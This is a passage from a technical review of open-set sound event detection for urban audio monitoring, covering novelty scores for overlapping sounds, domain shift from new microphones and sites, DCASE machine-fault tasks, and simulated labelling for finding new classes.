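*Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) points out that overlapping sounds add together, whereas a near object in a photograph covers a far one. The recording therefore still contains the excavator's energy while the dog is barking, but the highest-score rule does not use that energy.

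Using all the scores does not solve the problem by itself. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, propose a score for images that adds up the evidence for every known class:

familiarity(x) = Σ log(1 + exp(a(k))),

where a(k) is the logit of class k. On a collection of everyday photographs, this cut FPR95 from 43.5% for the largest logit to 33.5%, with known inputs as the positives. But Wang and colleagues count an image as unknown only if it contains no known class at all. By that definition a clip with a dog and an excavator is known. A class with a score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94 and adds 3.0 to the sum, so a clip with a dog, a siren and an excavator can look about twice as familiar as a clip with only a dog.

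Distances in the embedding have a different weakness, because they may not distinguish an unknown sound from a new combination of known ones. The embedding of a dog and an excavator will probably differ from that of a dog alone, but so will the embedding of a dog and a siren if no training clip contained both. Fifty-four known classes can form 1,431 pairs and 24,804 groups of three, so a training set is likely to miss many of them. Sridhar and Cartwright warn that an open-set model may reject a new combination of familiar sounds as an unknown class.

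Unknown sounds can also raise the scores of known classes. In *The impact of non-target events in synthetic soundscapes for sound event detection* (2021), a detector trained on scenes with only its ten household classes reported "dishes" 1,478 times in clips that contained none of the ten. Adding other sounds to the training scenes cut these false detections to 395. The added sounds were probably of the same kinds as those in the test clips, so the improvement applies to known unknowns.

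Other sounds also mask the detector's own classes. A version of the detector trained with the extra sounds scored 43 out of 100 on test scenes that contained only its own classes, and 25 when the scenes also contained other sounds.

### Detecting unknowns in one-second mixtures

Sridhar and Cartwright first posed this problem for audio clips with several labels. For each clip, a system must name the known classes and decide whether any unknown class is present.

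They took 7,600 recordings of single sounds from 89 classes and used Scaper, a program that builds artificial sound scenes, to place one to four of them in each ten-second scene. They varied the pitch and speed of each sound and cut a one-second clip around it, which produced about 500,000 clips. To reduce the influence of any one choice of unknown classes, they divided the classes into five groups and ran the experiment five times, holding out a different pair of groups each time.

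| System | Accuracy at detecting unknowns |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-label classifier | 57.4% |
| Classifier with one class for every combination of sounds | 59.1% |
| Separation network, then a classifier for each sound | 54.3% |
| Perfectly separated sounds, softmax rule | 61.1% |
| Perfectly separated sounds, OpenMax | 61.2% |

For the last two rows, the classifier received the original recordings before Scaper mixed them, so no sounds overlapped. It scored only about four points higher than the ordinary classifier, roughly the same as the variation between the five runs. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in rejecting a single unfamiliar sound. The classifier was not very good with familiar sounds either. On clips that contained only known classes, its mean average precision was 0.59 with perfectly separated sounds and 0.40 with mixtures.

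Sridhar and Cartwright do not report what share of test clips contained an unknown sound, so the 57.4% accuracy is hard to interpret. If all classes were equally common and Scaper drew each sound independently, about 40% of one-sound clips and 64% of two-sound clips would contain an unknown sound. A program that gave every clip the same answer could then score between 50% and about 64%, depending on the proportion of clips with two sounds.

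They chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on a small tuning set that included unknown classes. Those thresholds could have flagged everything or nothing, so even a useless detector should have scored close to what a constant answer would. The weakest system scored 54.3%, so a constant answer would probably score no more than about that, and the ordinary classifier beat the constant answer by perhaps three to seven points.

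The systems with separated sounds also received the true number of sounds in each clip. Under the same assumptions about class frequency, a program that answered "unknown" whenever that number was two or more, without using the audio, would be right at least 60% of the time. The best systems in the table were right about as often.

### Why real separation did worse than none

Sridhar and Cartwright trained their separation network without recordings of isolated sounds, using mixture invariant training. This method adds two clips together, and the network splits the sum into eight tracks. The loss is low if some grouping of the tracks rebuilds the two original clips, so spreading one sound over several tracks does not raise the loss.

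The software then kept the m loudest tracks, where m was the true number of sounds. For a recording of a dog and an excavator, m is 2. If the network spreads a loud bark over two tracks, the software keeps both and discards the excavator. When the sounds are faint, the loudest track may contain only background noise.

False alarms also accumulate, because the rule flags a clip if any of its tracks looks unfamiliar. If each track of a known sound has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clip with three such tracks has a 14% chance. Separation probably raises that figure by damaging the tracks, since a siren with a piece missing may not resemble the sirens in training.

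A later experiment suggests which clips were affected most. In *Compositional Audio Representation Learning*, Sridhar and Cartwright (2024) tested how well several systems identified known classes in the same kind of mixture. The table gives mean average precision by the number of sounds in the clip.

| System | One sound | Two sounds | Three sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mixture, no separation | 0.554 | 0.262 | 0.182 |
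| Separation network | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.323 |
| One embedding per source | 0.629 | 0.454 | 0.371 |

Separation helped when sounds overlapped and hurt when they did not. Over all clips it scored lower, at 0.370 against 0.476. It may have failed in the 2023 test for the same reason, by splitting single sounds, although that test used a different embedding network and involved unknown classes.

The last row shows the new method. Its network turns each clip into six embeddings, each intended for one source, and learns by rebuilding the features of the whole clip from them. It does not reconstruct the separate sounds as audio. Also training with class labels raised the overall score from 0.578 to 0.698.

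One could compute a novelty score for each of the six embeddings separately, so that a dog in one would not mask an excavator in another, but the paper doesn't test this. Sridhar and Cartwright trained a new classifier with labelled examples of 34 classes absent from the original training. It reached a mean average precision of up to 0.70 on old and new classes together, which is evidence that the embeddings can represent new classes once a person has labelled them.

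### WOOT and the "eventness" score

A reviewer with a ten-second recording also needs to know when the unknown sound occurs. WOOT, the open-world detector by Pham and colleagues, reports a start and end time for each event. It uses 18 queries, which are learned lists of numbers that can each come to represent one event in the clip. For every query, the network computes the times, the class probabilities and an "eventness" score, which estimates whether the query has found a sound event of any kind:

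eventness(q) = exp(−d(q)²).

Here d(q) is the Mahalanobis distance from the query's features to the centre of a single Gaussian fitted to events of every class. WOOT treats a small distance as a sign that some event is happening, whereas a novelty score based on this distance treats a large one as a sign of an unknown class. Eventness is 0.90 at d² = 0.1 and 0.05 at d² = 3. The software multiplies eventness by the class probability. Ideally, the excavator gets a high eventness and a low probability for every known class, and the system reports an unknown event.

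This assumes that unknown events resemble known events more than they resemble background noise. That seems reasonable for a new kind of hammering, but less so for a steady hum.

Pham and colleagues took the eventness score from PROB, an image detector that also serves as their baseline, and made two main changes. The first splits each query's features into a part shared by all events and a part specific to the class. A small network computes the shared part, and subtracting it from the original features leaves the specific part. The model computes eventness from the shared part alone and uses only the specific part for the class probabilities. A loss term penalises the absolute cosine between the two parts. For features (3, 4), the penalty is 0 if the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4), which are at right angles, and 0.55 if they are (3, 2) and (0, 2).

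The second change is to training. PROB pairs each labelled event with one query and treats the other queries as background or unknown. If another query correctly finds half of the same jackhammer event, PROB still trains that query not to classify the sound as a jackhammer. As a result, PROB often reported an unknown event on top of a known one. WOOT also accepts partial matches if the query assigns high confidence to the right class and most of its time span lies inside the event.

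Accepting more matches may cause several queries to learn to detect the same event, leaving fewer free for unknown ones. In the last 100 passes through the data, WOOT adds a diversity loss, the average cosine similarity between the features of unmatched queries. Minimizing this loss pushes these queries towards different sounds.

### Recall rises, but nobody counts the false alarms

Pham and colleagues tested WOOT on *URBAN-SED* (2017), a set of 10,000 synthetic street scenes with ten classes and about five events per scene. In the first stage, the known classes were air conditioners, idling engines and jackhammers, and the other seven were unknown. The second stage added street music, dog barks and children playing to the known classes. The third added the last four, so no unknowns remained.

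| Stage | Known classes | Unknown events found, WOOT | Unknown events found, PROB | F1 on all known classes, WOOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 28.6% | 21.4% | 48.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 33.4% | 27.7% | 24.6 |
| 3 | 10 | none to find | none to find | 24.1 |

F1 combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of real events that the detector finds, and has a maximum of 100. A reported event counts as correct only if its class and times are right.

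In the first stage, splitting the features alone raised unknown recall from 21.4% to 25.2%, the new training procedure alone raised it to 23.0%, and the two together raised it to 28.6%. WOOT still missed about two thirds or more of the unknown events in both stages.

The detector also became much worse at recognizing the classes it had already learned. F1 on the first three classes fell from 48.4 to 23.5 after the second stage, even though training replayed 200 stored examples of each old class. The same underlying network scored 37.0 when trained on all ten classes at once, while the detector trained in stages scored 24.1.

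Pham and colleagues report recall but do not count false alarms for unknown events. They explain that their data do not label every possible unknown sound, so a detection that matches no label may still be correct. This is a fair reason not to score false alarms in real recordings. However, the scenes in *URBAN-SED* are computer-generated, and every foreground event is labelled with its time and class, so the team could have counted false alarms there.

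The count matters because WOOT can find more unknown events by using more queries. Going from 12 queries to 30 raised first-stage recall from 20.9% to 36.2% and lowered F1 on known classes only from 47.9 to 46.3. The test does not penalise unknown events that the extra queries report by mistake. A street microphone produces 8,640 ten-second clips a day. If each clip had one false unknown, a reviewer who spent 4.8 seconds on each would need 11.5 hours to check them all.

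The human reviewer is also simulated. Between stages, WOOT receives the full labelled training set for the new classes, whether or not it flagged any of them. The second stage used 4,469 clips with 7,872 labelled events, which would take a person about 56 hours to label at the 45 seconds per clip that the port of Valencia budgeted. WOOT's low recall therefore has no effect on what it learns next, whereas in a real deployment an excavator it missed would supply no training examples.

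### Finding sounds without naming them

Werning and Haeb-Umbach separate detection from classification. Their method, audio diarization, marks when each sound starts and stops and groups repeats of the same class, but does not name the groups. It adapts a technique that determines who spoke when in a meeting, even if the speakers were not in the training data.

The network has four output channels, each of which estimates from moment to moment whether a sound is active. No channel has a fixed class. To achieve this, Werning and Haeb-Umbach use permutation-invariant training:

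1. List the classes that occur in the training clip, with the times at which each is active.
2. Try every way of assigning these classes to channels. The remaining channels should stay silent.
3. Compute the loss for each assignment.
4. Train the network on the assignment with the lowest loss.

In a clip with a dog in the first half and a siren in the second, channel A might output 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, while channel B outputs 0.2 and 0.8. Assigning the dog to A and the siren to B gives an average loss of 0.16 over the two channels. The reverse assignment gives 1.96, so training uses the first assignment. In another clip, the dog could go to channel B without penalty. The network therefore learns to put different sounds on different channels, which may also work for a class it has never encountered.

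For their main test, Werning and Haeb-Umbach started with DESED, the collection of household recordings, and mixed an animal sound from another collection into each clip that had room for one. The animals were cows, frogs, hens, pigs, sheep and crows, none of which is a DESED class. The error measure is

error = (false-alarm time + missed time + confused time) / total time of labelled sound,

where confused time is time that the system assigned to the wrong group. Diarization had an error of 34.6%, against 45.3% for a closed-set detector. When the added sounds came from known classes instead, the errors were almost equal, at 35.4% and 35.9%. Unseen classes therefore raised the closed-set detector's error by about nine points and did not raise that of diarization. On the original recordings, with no additions, the closed-set detector was better, at 16.9% against 20.7%, though it had also trained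 on more data.

Diarization missed 39.2% of the duration of added sounds from unseen classes and 33.5% for those from known classes, compared with 15% to 18% for sounds already in the recordings. The overall error does not show this difference. Most of the difficulty thus seems to come from combining two collections with different recording conditions and labelling. The training labels may also contribute. When a DESED clip contains a sound outside the ten classes, the training target for that sound is silence, which discourages the network from reporting sounds that diarization is meant to find.

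In a further test, each clip contained two examples of the same new class, one in each half. The system missed both in 55.8% of clips and one in 17.4%. It put both on the same channel in 26.2% and on different channels in 0.6%, so when it found both sounds, it grouped them correctly about 98% of the time. With known classes, it missed both in 53.9% of clips, so novelty again explains little of the failure.

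That grouping could save a reviewer from hearing the same noise twice, but it applies only within one clip. The excavator may be on channel 2 in one recording and channel 4 in the next, so the software would still need to compare embeddings to group the excavator sounds from a whole day. It would also need a novelty score, because diarization marks known sounds, such as dogs and cars, as well as the excavator.

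### Comparing the results, and the limits of synthetic mixtures

The figures of 57.4%, 33.4% and 34.6% use different measures and cannot be compared directly. A detector that reported unknown events at every possible time would have very high recall in WOOT's test. In Sridhar and Cartwright's test, its accuracy would equal the share of clips that contain an unknown, and in the diarization test, its false alarms would produce a very large error. None of the three studies reports how many unknown sounds a reviewer would find per clip heard.

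The test clips also differ from what a street microphone records. Every clip in Sridhar and Cartwright's test contains at least one sound event, so the test cannot measure how often the highest-score rule would flag recordings of a quiet street. The scenes in URBAN-SED have a constant artificial background hum, which probably makes events easier to pick out than against real traffic.

Loudness may matter even more. Werning and Haeb-Umbach added each sound at the same average energy as the original recording. *The impact of non-target events in synthetic soundscapes for sound event detection* tentatively estimates that in real recordings, sounds outside the target list are 10 to 15 decibels quieter than target sounds, or a tenth to a thirtieth of the energy. If that holds in street recordings, known sounds will mask unknown ones more strongly than in the diarization test.

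Pham and colleagues also tested WOOT on real audio, using DESED's public evaluation set, which consists of 692 YouTube clips according to the French research institute Inria. WOOT found 18.3% of unknown events in the first stage and 14.0% in the second, compared with 28.6% and 33.4% in the synthetic scenes. The two sets contain different classes, so the change to real recordings may not explain the whole drop.

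In *MixCards*, Sridhar, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that implausible timing, loudness and combinations of sounds can make a benchmark measure artefacts of the mixing process. They built 4,884 scenes by copying these properties from YouTube recordings and replacing the original sounds with other recordings. These scenes were closer to real audio than random mixtures were. They used the scenes to test audio-language models, which describe sounds in words. The strongest model averaged only about 60% across the parts of its descriptions, and the models struggled to detect and time speech and sound effects. Asking such a model to list every sound in a clip is therefore not yet a reliable way to find sounds masked by others.

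A city could use the same approach to test its own monitor. Its engineers could take the timing and loudness of events from a week of street recordings and insert recordings of machines that were not in the classifier's training data, at the levels a passing truck reaches. Because they would know where they had placed each machine sound, they could measure how many the monitor misses when a dog barks or a siren sounds at the same time.

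## Experiments that change the recording environment

If the city replaces its street microphone in the same week that the vacuum excavator arrives, either change can raise the novelty scores, and the reviewer can't tell from the scores alone which one did.

A one-dimensional embedding shows how this happens. Jackhammer clips have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the novelty score is the distance from 0. A threshold of 2 flags about 5% of them. If the new microphone adds 1.5 to every embedding, the same threshold flags 31%, although the jackhammers haven't changed. If all known sounds shifted this much, the reviewer would receive about 5,300 clips a day from one microphone, or seven hours of listening, instead of fewer than 900.

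In a longer embedding, small shifts add up. When a microphone adds the same vector b to every embedding, the average squared distance from a class mean μ grows by the squared length of b:

mean of ‖z + b − μ‖² = mean of ‖z − μ‖² + ‖b‖².

The Tianjin system's embedding has 64 numbers. If they vary independently and a change of microphone shifts each one by half a standard deviation, the average squared distance rises from 64 to 80. A threshold that previously flagged 5% of clips from known classes as unknown then flags about 37%.

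Noise can also make the detector miss an unknown class. If an excavator clip lies at 4 in quiet conditions and heavy traffic lies near 0, a clip in which traffic drowns out most of the excavator may lie near 1, where the detector accepts it as known. A new microphone can have the same effect, for example by moving an unknown sound from −3 to −1.5, so that its distance from 0 falls below the threshold.

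*COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, points out that "far" unknowns in standard tests differ from the training images in conditions as well as in class, which makes them easier to detect. Audio tests that take their unknown sounds from a second collection, such as Werning and Haeb-Umbach's diarization tests, have the same problem. A test that separates the two effects needs known and unknown classes, each under both old and new conditions. Most of the experiments below lack at least one of these four combinations.

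### Classifiers that rely on the background

If every jackhammer clip in the training set has traffic behind it, a classifier can learn to treat traffic as evidence of a jackhammer. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) measured how much few-shot classifiers depend on such background sounds. They took sounds from five public collections and mixed each foreground class, such as coughing, with four unrelated background classes, such as church bells. The background was 8 decibels quieter than the foreground, or about a sixth of its power. After checks by human annotators, they kept 16,378 of 50,116 mixtures.

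In each trial, the classifier receives one or five labelled clips per class and then classifies ten more from each. In the matched version, the test clips of a class have the same backgrounds as its labelled clips. In the changed version, they have other backgrounds, some of which also occur with other classes. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on four large pre-trained audio models, using five labelled clips per class, first for matched and then for changed backgrounds.

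| Pre-trained model | Nearest class mean | Cosine classifier | Label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.3% → 87.0% | 95.3% → 86.6% | 97.4% → 95.7% |
| AST | 95.9% → 87.4% | 96.4% → 87.3% | 97.6% → 95.1% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% → 80.0% | 94.4% → 82.1% | 97.5% → 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.7% → 85.0% | 94.9% → 84.5% | 98.2% → 96.7% |

With CLAP and class means, the error rate nearly tripled, from 4.7% to 13.0%. Part of the increase came from losing the matched background, which had helped classification. Several methods were more accurate on clips with no background than on clips with changed backgrounds, but less accurate than on clips with matched ones.

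Extra labelled clips can make a classifier depend more on the background. With a small network and class means, changing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by 2 points with one labelled clip per class and by 11 points with five. Five clips that share a few backgrounds make those backgrounds look like part of the class. However, accuracy with one clip was only 52% before the change, so it had less room to fall, and a few methods showed no loss in that setting.

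Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that a new background mostly shortens the embedding rather than changing its direction. If so, new backgrounds would distort the energy score in particular. Halving the logits from (6, 3, 3) to (3, 1.5, 1.5) lowers the log-sum from 6.09 to 3.37, so a familiar sound with an unfamiliar background looks much more novel. A score that compares only directions would be unaffected. But the table gives reason to doubt this explanation for large models, because the cosine classifier ignores length and still lost about as much accuracy as class means did.

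Label propagation lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points. It links similar test clips and spreads labels along those links, so it classifies the whole batch together. A street monitor has plenty of unlabelled clips to link. However, every batch in the benchmark held equal numbers of clips from each class and no unknown classes. On the street, the method would give a cluster of clips from an unknown class, such as excavators, one of the five known labels.

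Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Conditioned Representation Selection for Audio Few-Shot Learning*, tried to remove the background from the embedding. They found that 10% of the 640 channels in a trained network accounted for 83% of the change between matched and changed backgrounds, and that the affected channels varied by class. Their method, SampleSelect, adds a small network that scores the channels for each clip, keeps the highest-scoring 70% and sets the rest to zero. Training uses one loss that rewards correct classification and another that pulls together clips of the same class with different backgrounds. The second loss requires background labels, which a city would seldom have.

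With five labelled clips per class, SampleSelect raised accuracy on changed backgrounds from 63.3% to 68.2%. Accuracy on matched backgrounds also rose, from 74.4% to 77.5%, so the gap shrank only from 11.1 to 9.4 points. Most of the gain therefore applied to both kinds of background. Selecting channels at random scored only 1.3 points below the learned selection.

SampleSelect had the best accuracy on changed backgrounds among the methods it was compared with, but these did not include DN4, which compares small pieces of the spectrogram instead of one summary of each clip. In the SpurAudio tests, DN4 reached 78.4% with the same type of network. The two teams trained their networks separately, so the ten-point difference between SampleSelect and DN4 may not all be due to the method. Neither paper tests novelty scores, but when a changed background shifts a clip's embedding, distance to the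 class mean probably becomes less reliable both for classifying known sounds and for detecting new ones.

### New devices and new places

The DCASE scene data allow researchers to separate the effect of the recording device from that of the city. In *Over-Parameterization and Generalization in Audio Classification* (2021), the training clips all come from one device, and the test clips come from that device and several others. Each combination of city and scene appears only in training or only in testing, so the difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar devices is not due to how familiar the cities are. The paper describes the loss of accuracy on new devices as significant and attributes it to differences in level, dynamic range and frequency response.

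Frequency response is the easiest of these to correct. If a microphone doubles the energy in one frequency band, it adds the same constant to the logarithm of that band's energy in every frame, and software can subtract it. Distortion of loud sounds can't be corrected this simply, and neither can the effect of either change on an embedding several layers later.

In *Online incremental learning for audio classification using a pretrained audio model*, Mulimani and Mesaros (2025) trained a classifier on recordings of ten scenes from nine European cities, using a pre-trained network that stayed fixed. The classifier learned from labelled clips of one city at a time and could not return to clips from earlier cities. After all nine cities, choosing the scene with the nearest class mean was correct for only 47.7% of test clips.

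Their alternative multiplies the embedding by random weights to get 8,192 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and keeps two running totals: K, the sum of these features for each class, and G, which records how the features vary together. The classifier's weights are

W = (G + λI)⁻¹K,

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable and I is the identity matrix. The inverse reduces the weight of features that are large together in many classes, rather as the inverse covariance does in the Mahalanobis distance. Accuracy rose to 61.4%, slightly above the 60.3% of a linear classifier trained on all nine cities at once. So the fixed embedding did contain information about scenes that distances to simple averages missed. But the method had labels from every city, and the test had no unknown scenes.

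A new place may also change the known sounds. In *Localized time-frequency representation learning for bioacoustic classification in complex soundscapes* (2025), Hexeberg, Chitre and colleagues trained a bird classifier on recordings from Singapore and ran it on 11,092 recordings of the same species from elsewhere. It detected the labelled species at least once in 27.8% of them. For one species, the large-tailed nightjar, the classifier failed on 46 recordings. Of those, 17 contained a type of call that was absent from the training data, so a better microphone correction would not have helped with them.

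### Machine faults in two recording conditions

DCASE has run a yearly task on anomalous machine sounds since 2020 and has included domain shift since 2021, which probably makes it the longest-running public test of novelty detection under changed conditions. The task tests whether a system can detect faults when its training data contain only sounds from healthy machines. Systems output an anomaly score and don't name new classes.

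*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) defines two domains for each machine. The source domain is the original condition, with 990 training clips of the healthy machine, and the target domain is a changed condition, with only ten. The change may be in the machine's speed or load, the microphone's position or the background noise. Test clips have no domain label, and systems must use one threshold for both domains.

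Since 2023 the task has also had a "first-shot" rule, under which the final test uses types of machine that don't appear in the development data. Teams therefore can't tune their settings on examples of faults in those machines. A factory with a new machine is in the same position, as is a city monitoring for unknown sounds.

The organisers' simplest baseline is an autoencoder that scores clips by reconstruction error. On the 2025 development data for fans, its AUROC was 71.0 in the source domain and 38.8 in the target domain. The target figure compares healthy clips from the target domain with faulty clips from both domains. A healthy fan in the new conditions scored as more anomalous than a faulty fan in 61% of these pairs, so a reviewer would, on average, reach the faulty clips sooner by starting with the lowest scores.

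The 2026 edition adds a second microphone farther from the machine, which lets teams estimate the background noise. In *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026) report a similar drop for a toy car, from 75.6 to 37.9, though the baseline uses only the nearer microphone. They made the recordings in laboratories, with factory and suburban noise played through loudspeakers, and simulated some of the development data.

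The official score combines AUROC in each domain with a version of AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates of 10% or less. Random scoring gives about 50. In DCASE (2025), the best team scored 61.6 and the better of two baselines scored 56.5. In DCASE (2026), the best team scored 70.2, the next team 65.5 and the better baseline 59.8. The winner's lead over the baseline doubled, but the machines and the available recordings also changed, so progress can't be measured by comparing the two years' scores directly.

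### Local thresholds and local normalisation

The easiest remedy for a shift is to set a separate threshold for each site. In the one-number example, the city could collect ordinary clips from the new microphone and raise the threshold to about 3.1, which would again flag 5% of them. The detector would still flag an excavator whose embedding had moved from 3 to 4.5, but it would also still miss the sound that had moved from −3 to −1.5, because a new threshold doesn't change the ranking of clips.

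Thresholds worked poorly in the machine task. In 2025, the baseline and nine of the 35 teams flagged every test clip on all eight machines. Thresholds don't count towards the official score, so some teams may not have tried very hard to set them well. But Zhang and Li (2026) did try in *Robust Train-Normal Calibration for First-Shot Machine Sound Anomaly Detection*, where they attributed the problem to "unstable normal-score tails" and calibrated their scores on healthy training clips. Their best entry scored 55.2, below the baseline, and DCASE lists its recall as 0% on three of the five machines and about 3% on the other two. Even the 2026 winner's thresholds imply false-alarm rates of very roughly 17% to 65%, depending on the machine.

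Unlike these teams, the city knows which microphone recorded each clip, so it can set a separate threshold for each microphone. It also has 17,280 windows a day from each one, while the teams had only ten target clips, too few to estimate where the highest 5% of scores begin.

Normalising the scores by local data can also change the order of the clips. One version divides a clip's distance to its nearest training clip by the typical distance between that training clip and its neighbours. Suppose the source training clips lie 1 unit apart and the few target training clips lie 4 units apart. A healthy target clip 3 units from its nearest training clip scores 3/4 = 0.75, while a faulty source clip 2 units from its nearest training clip scores 2/1 = 2. The faulty clip therefore ranks as more anomalous, whereas plain distances would have ranked the healthy clip higher.

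Normalising by local spacing depends on a good choice of neighbours. If the software averages over 20 neighbours and there are only ten target clips, at least half the neighbours must come from the source domain, and the estimate of local spacing will be wrong. *Mind the Gap* (2026) aims to make the normalisation more robust by detecting when the neighbours extend beyond a cluster.

The second DCASE baseline uses a related method, measuring reconstruction error with a Mahalanobis distance, once with the source covariance and once with the target covariance, and keeping the smaller value. A clip therefore passes if it looks normal in either domain. This raised target AUROC from 37.9 to 53.2 for the 2026 toy car but had no effect for the 2025 fan.

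Results on the development machines also did not reliably predict whether the method would work on new ones. In 2025, the method improved target AUROC on three of seven development machines, then scored higher than plain reconstruction error in the final test, 56.5 to 54.4. In 2026, it improved target AUROC on five of seven but scored lower in the final test, 54.8 to 59.8. A city that chooses a normalisation method based on tests on one street should therefore expect to test it again on other streets.

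### Adapting the embedding

If a microphone adds a constant to every embedding, software can estimate the constant from unlabelled clips and subtract it. The usual estimate is the average embedding at the new site minus the average in training. This is correct only if the new site has the same mix of sounds as the training set. Suppose engines lie at −2 and jackhammers at +2, and the training set contains equal numbers of each, so the average is 0. On a new street where 90% of clips are engines and the rest are jackhammers, the average is −1.6 even with the same microphone. Subtracting it moves engines to −0.4, almost halfway to the jackhammers' original position, and makes a classifier that was working well less accurate.

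Augmentation instead is meant to prepare the network before deployment by training it on altered recordings. Hexeberg and colleagues used natural alterations, recording the same sounds on two microphones about ten metres apart and training the network to give both recordings similar embeddings. This pre-training improved performance outside Singapore by a relative 18.8%, which suggests that the classifier would have detected about 23% of the recordings without it instead of 28%. The gain is useful, but the classifier still missed most of the recordings. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit from artificial alterations, which are small changes to the training inputs chosen to cause errors.

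Augmentation needs no local data, so a new class at the site can't be treated as background during training. But like the losses that make classes compact, augmentation can make the classifier ignore the differences between an excavator and the known classes, so the city should test on held-out classes before and after augmentation.

### When adaptation absorbs the excavator

Every method that learns from unlabelled local audio assumes that the audio contains mostly known sounds. A vacuum excavator working on the street for a week breaks this assumption.

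If the excavator is in 10% of the windows and the software resets the threshold to flag the top 5%, the detector can flag at most half of the excavator windows, however high they score. Nearest-neighbour scores are even more vulnerable if the software adds local clips to its reference set. With k = 50, an excavator visit of just over four minutes adds 50 five-second windows. After that, each new excavator clip has 50 close neighbours, so the detector scores it as familiar even though no reviewer has labelled the sound.

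Cleaning the spectrogram can have the same effect. The Singapore system estimates the usual level of each frequency band in a recording and removes everything that isn't well above that level. This suits birdsong, which comes in short bursts, but it would erase the hum of a machine that runs throughout the recording. Hexeberg and colleagues also trained a reject class on 1,893 sounds that had caused false alarms at one of their sites. A city that did the same without listening to the clips could train its monitor to reject the excavator as background.

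*Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) offers a partial safeguard. Its ship-sound recogniser switches between two detectors, one for familiar recording conditions and one for changed ones. It chooses between them by tracking a low quantile of the novelty scores, the level that only the most ordinary clips fall below. A new hydrophone raises this quantile because it raises nearly all the scores, whereas a few unknown ships raise the highest scores but hardly affect the lowest.

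In the one-number example, 20% of jackhammer clips score below 0.25. This 20th-percentile score rises only to 0.28 if a distant unknown class makes up 10% of the stream, but the new microphone raises it to 0.70. The method fails when the unknown class dominates the stream. If the excavator ran all morning, for example, even the lowest scores would come mostly from the excavator. A city could reduce this risk by measuring over several weeks.

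When the city replaces a microphone, it can avoid much of the problem by running the old and new ones side by side for a few days. Both record the same sounds, so the average difference between their embeddings estimates the shift caused by the new microphone, whatever the mix of classes. If an excavator were nearby, both microphones would record it, so its sound would not be mistaken for an effect of the new microphone. A new street has no old microphone to compare with, so a person has to confirm that the clips contain known sounds before the software adapts to them. Reviewers could also label each sensor's clips separately, but they would have to listen to more clips.

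## Simulated labelling: how many clips must be heard to find the new classes

A city that wants to compare ten query strategies with real reviewers has to pay for the listening ten times. Researchers usually simulate the reviewer instead:

1. Take a collection in which people have already labelled every clip, and hide the labels.
2. Let the query strategy pick a batch of clips, often between 10 and 100.
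3. Reveal the labels of those clips, as if a person had just supplied them.
4. Retrain the classifier on all the labels revealed so far, and return to step 2.
5. Plot the number of classes found, or the classifier's accuracy, against the number of clips labelled.

Most of the evidence on choosing clips for review comes from simulations like this. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell reviewed 66 studies of particular animal groups, and only 20 reported a deployment in real monitoring.

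The benchmark is listening to clips chosen at random. If a class occurs in a share p of the clips, the chance of hearing it at least once in n random clips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an archive contains 15 classes: five that each occur in 10% of the clips, five in 1% and five in 0.1%. After 200 random clips, a reviewer can expect to have found all five common classes, 4.3 of the middle five and 0.9 of the rare five, or about ten in total. To have a 90% chance of finding a particular rare class, the reviewer would need to hear about 2,300 clips, which takes about three hours at 4.8 seconds each.

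### Finding every class

Novel class identification aims to find as many new classes as possible per clip heard. Kath and colleagues, who formally introduced the task, measure performance both overall and by class presence, which presumably means how often a class occurs. An overall count is not enough because two strategies could each find ten classes while one of them missed every rare class.

The initial experiments compared 44 configurations on five wildlife datasets in which clips can carry several labels. The configurations came from four families: methods based on existing embeddings, self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled audio), similarity learning (training a network to judge whether two clips are alike) and audio-language models. Audio-language models performed best.

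*Active and Transfer Learning for Efficient Identification of Species* (Kath, Gouvea and Sonntag, 2024), an earlier pilot by the same team, tested four combinations of pre-trained models and query strategies. Uncertainty sampling found species faster than random listening, and diversity sampling found them more slowly. Diversity sampling improved when the team adjusted the embedding using the labels collected so far, which shows how much the embedding matters. The uncertainty sampling result is some evidence against the one-dimensional example of the engine and the jackhammer, in which uncertainty sampling never reached the excavator. It possibly did better here because an unfamiliar animal often gets middling scores for several species, which makes it uncertain as well as new. Uncertainty sampling would still miss an excavator that scores like a perfect jackhammer.

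DFKI, where the team works, says its annotation workflows cut the work by a factor of about two to four. If the saving were the same for rare classes as for common ones, the three hours for one rare class would fall to about 45 to 90 minutes.

Novelty scores can also be used to choose which items to label. A student thesis, *Novelty detection with Active Class-Incremental Learning on Long-tailed datasets*, tested this on two large photograph collections and found every class with 59.1% and 57.6% less annotation. These photographs mostly show one clear subject, so the reduction may be smaller for overlapping street sounds.

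### Searching by description

An audio-language model has one network that turns a clip into an embedding and another that turns text into an embedding of the same length. Training uses a contrastive loss like the one that makes known classes compact, but pairs each clip with its caption instead of with another clip of its class. The loss is low when each clip lies closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A user can then type a phrase and rank the archive by similarity to it, without supplying a recording.

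This helps discovery if the captions covered the relevant sounds. *Transferable Models for Bioacoustics with Human Language Supervision* (2023) introduced BioLingual, a model that was trained on more than a million pairs of animal recordings and captions and can identify over a thousand species. *NatureLM-audio* (Robinson, Miron and colleagues, 2024) reported the best results to that date on classifying species absent from training. Such coverage is probably one reason audio-language models came first in the comparison of 44 configurations. A species can be new to a particular survey but familiar to a model trained on recordings from around the world. Vacuum excavators probably appear in far fewer captions than songbirds.

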